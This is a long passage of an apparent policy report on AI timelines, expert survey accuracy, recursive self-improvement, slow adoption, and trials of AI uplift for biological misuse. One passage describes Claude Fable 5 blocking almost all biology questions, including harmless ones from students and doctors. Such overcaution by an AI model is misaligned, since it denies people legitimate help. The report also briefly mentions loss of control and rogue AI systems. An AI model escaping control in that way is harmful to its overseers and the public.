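| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Lifland's forecast ended up close to his original one. At the time of *AI 2027*, his median for a slightly stronger milestone was 2030, while the model then in use gave December 2028. He had added time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and later judged that he had been right to do so.

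The ranges are more useful than the medians for judging a ten-year wait. Halstead's model gave an automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Even with the lower figures, a government would need a strong reason to assume in its plans that coding won't be automated before 2036.

Two people using the same equations can still produce forecasts that differ by years. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, one forecaster wrote that, apart from the choice of inputs, much of the difference with Kokotajlo came from intuition about how far progress in coding agents would advance AI. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. New laws or a deliberate slowdown would push the dates back, so the forecasts are not predictions of what will happen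 regardless of what governments do.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which the forecasters later raised to about 75%. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But AI's speed-up of software research lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what it was when the scenario began. They rely most on a similar speed-up to forecast when the automated coder will arrive.

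### The November forecast

The dates moved much closer in November, after METR assessed the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year.

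Because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the three versions of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All six forecasters now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

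Most of the forecasters' simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their analysis of the August model using only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date was February 2027. The remaining simulations may be the ones with the right assumptions, but a model that assigned so little probability to present conditions may also have a structural error that filtering can't fix. The forecasters looked for such an error and reached no firm conclusion.

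Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Companies have reason to let researchers run more experiments as they become more productive, so some of the acceleration credited to AI may have come from additional computing power.

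Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. But the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so that figure leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

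METR's estimates are consistent with a smaller effect. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would considerably weaken the case for 2027 but barely change the chance of an automated coder by 2036, which the same forecasters already considered high in August.

### From automated research to a transformed world

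Getting from an automated coder to transformative AI depends on recursive self-improvement, which speeds up only if research improves software efficiency enough. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort per year grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it nears some physical limit. If *r* is 1, doublings come at a steady rate. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

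When an invention helps its own inventors, the feedback usually fades at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time in designing the next model but did not lead to runaway progress in photocopiers. Software looks more likely to sustain the feedback. In several fields, doubling research effort has typically more than doubled efficiency, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of a self-sustaining acceleration at roughly even. However, researchers in the historical cases also had increasing computing power, which AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would not have.

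This process may already be near enough for companies to watch for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a larger claim that does not require self-sustaining acceleration. They think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, starting soon after it can collectively do as much research as people do. They use a standard model from the economics of growth, in which

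growth rate of technology = *αS^λA^−β*

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and *β* at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620.

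Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so people alone would need more than 160 years to produce that roughly 1,000-fold increase. AI could supply it quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that better software and more chips were increasing the AI labor available for research about 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI never sets off a self-sustaining acceleration, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Even after they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments, this growth is about 1,000 times what is needed.

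If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, people and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. If a ten-year policy delay overlapped with that decade, a century of new technology could arrive before the rules were updated.

### What could slow it down

The factor of 1,000 depends on the form of the equation, as MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote. Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last, so extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do. In a version of the model that reflects this, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes technology advance only about thirteen times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for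 a century of technological progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

Physical work causes a similar problem, because drug trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse and pilot plants take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress can be fast even if some fields stand still, that a huge supply of AI reasoning would produce better simulations and experiments, and that robots could later do the experiments. These replies are more convincing for some outcomes than for others. A century's worth of progress in mathematics and computer science might leave hospitals and power stations much as they are now, but it could still make software attacks or the design of biological agents far easier.

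AI research has its own bottlenecks. If experiments are as important as ideas, a company cannot make up for a shortage of chips simply by running more AI researchers. Lifland thinks a shortage of suitable training data would probably delay the automated coder a little. Halstead suggests that progress may come to depend on AI's ability to reason soundly and do what its users intend, which may improve more slowly than narrow technical skill.

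People who expect a long wait usually dispute the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is expert at everything. Learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty may require data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but takes no firm side, and points out that METR's findings about Anthropic don't bear on the question. If the bottleneck is real, AI research could accelerate dramatically before AI transforms much of the economy.

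### Adoption and the danger premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a deeper objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use those products well. A laboratory breakthrough can speed up invention while barely affecting the other two. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they accept that AI may transform the world, but they expect this to take decades. They maintained this view in a 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani.

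Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after about forty years, once owners had redesigned buildings and reorganized work around many small motors. Each factory had to learn how to do this for itself, and a better motor would not have changed that. Similarly, a company that buys an AI system has to discover where it fails and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and it can learn much of this only by using the system.

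Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in work where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to demand long trials. Self-driving car companies likewise had to collect experience on real roads, gradually and under supervision, before they could safely remove the driver. Even when a tool spreads quickly, people may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

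This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change within a few years of a technical breakthrough. It also shows a gap in the AI Futures Model, whose milestones all describe what AI can do. AGI could arrive by 2030 but not transform the world until 2050. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore put the chance of transformative AI within ten years well below the chance of AGI in that time.

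Slow adoption is a much weaker objection to the premise about danger. To adopt AI, a hospital needs a reliable product, trained staff and insurers who will pay. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs a capable model and the means to act on its output, and can try again when the model makes a mistake. For loss of control, the relevant user may be the AI company itself, which gives its newest models access to its own computers months before any customer sees them. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of AI, and recursive self-improvement would take place in their internal research.

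Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is different from power, the ability to change the world, and that an AI system gains power only when people give it access to money, machinery or institutions. They expect companies that lose money from failures to be slow to grant this access. On misuse, they note that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, so they prefer to put defenses where the harm would occur. For biological weapons, that would include stronger controls on dangerous materials. A rogue system could also do less damage if adoption were slow and people still ran the power grid by hand.

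But defenses also have to spread, at the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for any other technology. Laboratories must install screening, hospitals must buy protective equipment, and thousands of organizations must update their software. An attacker needs to succeed only once and does not need anyone else to adopt anything. If adoption does take decades, the economy has longer to adjust to AI, but governments have more reason to start early on protections that work only when widespread.

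## What experts forecast, and how accurate they have been

The forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 come from six people who work closely together. Surveys collect the views of hundreds of researchers, economists and forecasters, most of whom expect AGI decades later than Lifland and colleagues do. Those later dates support waiting ten years to regulate less than they appear to, because respondents also gave the early years a substantial probability and most of them have underestimated AI's progress so far.

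### A one-in-five chance by 2039

The most useful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys the general public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments.

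The eighth wave of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered AGI. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

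The years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

or one in five. The same calculation gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' overall forecast therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, and a headline saying that they expect AGI by 2050 makes them sound slightly more confident than they are.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximation. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 10% chance of arriving by 2039. A second expert answers 95% and 25%, and a third answers 30% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 25%, again multiply to 20%. But the experts' individual chances for 2039 are 8%, 24% and 15%, and their median is 15%. Without the individual answers, one in five is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several percentage points in either direction.

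Even so, it affects whether a long timeline justifies waiting. If a measure takes three years to put in place, a government that waits ten years to start will be unprotected until late 2039. A typical LEAP expert can think that AGI will probably arrive after 2055 and still see about a one-in-five chance that it arrives before the delayed measure takes effect.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact using the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. This comes closer to a forecast of transformative AI. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10, for a total of 35%. The superforecasters' total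 was 31.5%.

Panelists thought AI was more likely to rival agriculture by 2040 than to meet the definition of AGI by 2039, partly because the impact figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians. Some panelists may also think that AI could matter that much without outperforming professionals in every office job. And it is easier to give a high rating on a loose scale than to agree that AI meets a demanding definition. The 35% is therefore a rough estimate, but it is more relevant than any AGI date to whether there is a substantial chance of transformative AI within about ten years.

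Experts expected slightly more impact from AI than they had when the institute first asked in mid-2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The ninth wave closed on 10 June and covered AI catastrophes and other dangers, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). At the end of July, the Council on Foreign Relations published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, about the world in 2035. The foreign policy experts in that survey disagreed widely about what the most advanced AI would be able to do by 2035, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace. They are better placed to judge governments than to judge AI models.

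### Forecasts of a vote

LEAP's panelists predicted whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether AGI itself would exist. There is no accepted test for AGI, and a vote at least gives the institute a result it can use to score forecasters.

The panel's vote could come well after AGI arrives. A company might use an AGI system internally for months before selling it, and panelists might argue for years about whether the system was really better in every occupation. An impressive product could also lead the panel to vote too early, but a definition this strict makes delay more likely. If so, the chance that AGI will exist by 2039 is higher than the chance that the panel will have recognized it by then. Confusingly, a footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sets a higher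 standard of skill than the main definition but a looser one for how many jobs AI must cover.

For an earlier LEAP question, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at that time as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this expected share, incorrectly, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Others repeated the error, including Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the panel's views with Amodei's prediction that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

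But a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. One forecaster might be sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case that 23% of the panel will call rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for the rapid scenario, and expect no votes for it otherwise. Both could reasonably answer 23%, although the first thinks a majority for the rapid scenario is impossible. After critics including the pseudonymous writer titotal raised the problem, the institute corrected its report in December 2025. Updates to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

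The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists gave the probability of a single event, a majority vote. Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress to be the lowest option. It included AI that could do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Someone who expected less could still choose it as the closest match, but would then look more optimistic about AI than they were.

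### What economists expect

Many of the same researchers used the three scenarios again in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, this time asking for probabilities. They surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

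Yet the median respondent in every group expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year. That is faster than the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run, but not unusual by the standards of the past century. The researchers then told respondents to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. In that case, experts as a whole forecast growth of about 4%, and economists 3.5%. At 4% the economy doubles in about 18 years, instead of 28 at 2.5%. Experts also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

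These effects are large, but the United States had similar growth after the Second World War. They are also hard to reconcile with a century of technological progress in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, or with LEAP's one-in-three chance that AI will rival agriculture in its impact. A technology can change how people live without its effects showing up fully in economic output, which may explain part of the difference. People may also have given high ratings on an impact scale without working out what those ratings implied for the economy.

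Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Economists who model the question are just as divided, and better measurements of AI models won't settle their dispute. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of "explosive" growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

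### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. The survey is now mainly useful as a warning that forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Some of the researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the researchers who were asked about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116.

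An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many people answered from a general impression. Perhaps "every task" made them think of a list of skills, while "every occupation" made them picture a world without surgeons or teachers.

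Researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations differ even over ten years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the individual answers. Researchers who estimated the chance that machines could do all tasks within ten years gave an average of 18%, while those who considered occupations gave 6%. Answers also varied with how researchers expressed their uncertainty. Those who named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task typically chose one 20 years away, but those who estimated the chance within 20 years typically said 30%.

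Adamczewski combined answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual estimates varied widely, with a quarter of researchers putting the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

When experts disagree this much, the choice between a median and an average matters. For each milestone Adamczewski examined, the median probability was lower than the average in the early years. A median of 5% is a poor guide to the risk if a quarter of the experts give more than 60%. Unless a government has reason to think those experts are mistaken, it should give their view some weight, as an average does. LEAP's one in five comes from medians, so it may be too low for this purpose.

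AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, when they were already out of date. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate, AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although formal validation could take several years.

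### How accurate recent forecasts have been

LEAP's experts were less pessimistic about mathematics than the researchers but were still surprised. In 2025, they gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, and AI seems to have done it in roughly the first year. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave such a breakthrough only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

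The panel also underestimated progress on standard tests. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again more than the average panelist, but AI reached 53% a year early.

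Experts' forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success show most clearly how they go wrong. The horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two forecasts imply that the doubling time would rise to more than two years after 2026. Either experts expected a severe slowdown right after 2026, or they didn't check the two answers against each other. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037.

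A different group forecast much more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about the end of that year. Most found the survey through the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and they were mostly junior and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half expected machines to be able to beat people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with what happened.

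| Question about the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
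| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The mathematics forecast was almost exact, and the software repair forecast was a little too high. Some of these forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced much better scores for its o3 model while the survey was open. But LEAP's panelists were further off on FrontierMath even though they forecast it months later and with more evidence, so their mistake could have been avoided.

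Both groups underestimated revenue. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

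Forecasters were about right on the economy as a whole. Most expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it has not had one. AI companies' revenue can far exceed forecasts and still be too small to notice in those figures, since $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US output.

Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. By September it had graded five well-known predictions, and four had failed. Three of those four were about 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would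 join the workforce that year. In the fourth, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The anonymous website chose its five predictions for their fame, so they are a poor sample, but Todd's set is also small and he chose it himself. Much of the disagreement is about how to treat lateness. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a failure in the website's ledger but as nearly a success for Todd. Todd's approach is more useful for policy that must last ten years. Hinton's prediction is harder to excuse. Radiologists are still in demand years later, because reading scans is only part of their job and hospitals adopt new tools slowly.

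### What the errors imply about transformative AI

Many of the underestimates have the same cause, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once, so ten missed forecasts of this kind may amount to one or two independent mistakes.

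Accuracy in forecasting test scores is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. Lifland had a median date for AGI of about 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. They differ largely because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress toward AGI, so AI could pass every test on schedule without changing Erdil's mind.

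Some surprises should still change minds. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, but AI's results in mathematics have shown that the gap is small, at least where a proof can be checked. This is strong evidence against long timelines that assumed AI couldn't produce original work, but weaker evidence against the view that AI will struggle with jobs where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. AI revenue, which has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, is better evidence on that point because customers pay for what they find useful.

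A rough calculation shows how much the forecast would change if experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that AGI, if it comes this century, will arrive within 13 years of the survey, and a 50% chance that it will arrive within 24 years. If they were right about how much progress AGI requires, but AI progresses one and a half times as fast as they assumed, the 25% and 50% dates move to about 2035 and 2042. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 then rises from 20% to about 32%, or to about 43% if progress is twice as fast.

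Both figures probably go too far. By the spring of 2026, the experts had already seen more than a year of the faster trend, so their answers included part of the correction. Some of what they were waiting for, such as workplace data or agreement among a panel, would also not arrive twice as fast just because mathematical results did. But they answered before AI's apparent solution to a Millennium Prize Problem and before METR reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. An estimate somewhat above one in five by 2039 seems fair. Defending a ten-year wait with these surveys would require a reason to think the experts overestimate AI progress, and their record so far mostly suggests that they underestimate it.

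## Experiments on whether AI helps people misuse biology

Researchers can already test part of the claim that AI could help people misuse biology. They measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do the same task.

The value of such an experiment depends on which part of an attack it tests. An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, make the biological agent, and release it in a way that causes harm. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so help raises the chance of success most at the hardest stage. Suppose a novice had a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and a 2% chance of making the agent. Perfect help with planning would double the overall chance of success, while perfect help with making the agent would multiply it by fifty.

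Making the agent has been the main barrier because laboratory work depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. Experienced biologists can tell from small visual cues whether an experiment is going well, and they know steps that nobody has written down. If AI could supply that knowledge or make it unnecessary, many more people might be able to make a weapon.

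### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The best-known test of this knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio published in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions in their own specialties and let them use any resource except AI and colleagues, and they averaged 22.1%. The best model at the time outscored 94% of the virologists, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

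The virologists' average of 22% is better than it sounds, because an answer earns credit only if it gets every statement in the question right. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all seven statements in a typical question right only 21% of the time. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. By the same arithmetic, it judged about 93% of statements correctly and made roughly 40% as many mistakes as the virologists did.

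OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the same questions and on three other tests. The expert score in the table is roughly the 80th percentile of the experts tested, except on the tacit knowledge test, where it is the score the experts' most common answers would earn. Astra refuses some questions that look dangerous, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

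| Test | Expert score | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, choosing all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, written answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the experts at correcting unpublished procedures but not published ones, even though published ones should be easier for a model trained on the published literature. The expert scores come from only 19 scientists on one test and 12 on the other, so differences in who took each test may explain part of this result. On the tacit knowledge questions, Astra passes only on the most cautious assumption about its refusals. OpenAI decided to treat the model as able to meaningfully help a novice trying to create a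 known biological threat, but acknowledged that laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

These scores are no longer unusual. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models in November on another test, about laboratory work with human pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference score of 31%. If so many models have the knowledge, restricting only the best one offers limited protection.

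### Planning exercises and the safeguards decision of May 2025

A planning exercise is closer to what an attacker would do, because people have to work out for themselves what to ask. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the first prominent study of this kind, found no benefit from AI. In the study, done for the policy research organization RAND, 15 teams of three played attackers and drafted plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. According to AI CERTs, each team spent up to 80 hours on its plan, and graders scored the plans on a nine-point scale of viability. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. According to RAND's summary, the models then available "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack."

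With so few teams, one unusually strong team could noticeably change an average. The researchers acknowledged this limitation in a passage quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. Walsh (2024) also warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the finding as conclusive. The study tested models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

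Anthropic got a different result with its Claude 4 models. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer errors that would have stopped the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had just 8 to 10 people each. It found no comparable trial reported by the other six developers it reviewed.

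Newer models probably explain much of the difference from RAND's result, but the participants also differed. RAND used expert teams, while Anthropic wanted to know how much AI would help non-experts, who have more to gain from advice.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These included automated filters for dangerous biological content in questions and answers, monitoring for attempts to get around the filters, and more than 100 measures to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make a weapon. The company's testers had found much greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes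 that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors", as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. OpenAI later gave its ChatGPT agent a similar precautionary rating, while acknowledging in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence of such a danger.

Both companies acted before the evidence was complete, as opponents of a ten-year wait want governments to do. The drawback for ordinary users became clear in 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent harmless questions from students and doctors to a weaker model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic (2026) reported cutting these diversions by about 85% after several weeks of work. If the original rule had been law, a legislature would probably have taken much longer to correct it.

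### What company tests found in 2026

Anthropic's statements about the danger have become firmer. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else.

The evidence Anthropic published in September is more mixed. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible. The model presented guesses as firm figures and made some errors of a factor of ten or more. Experts tended to catch such mistakes, while people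 without expertise tended to carry them forward.

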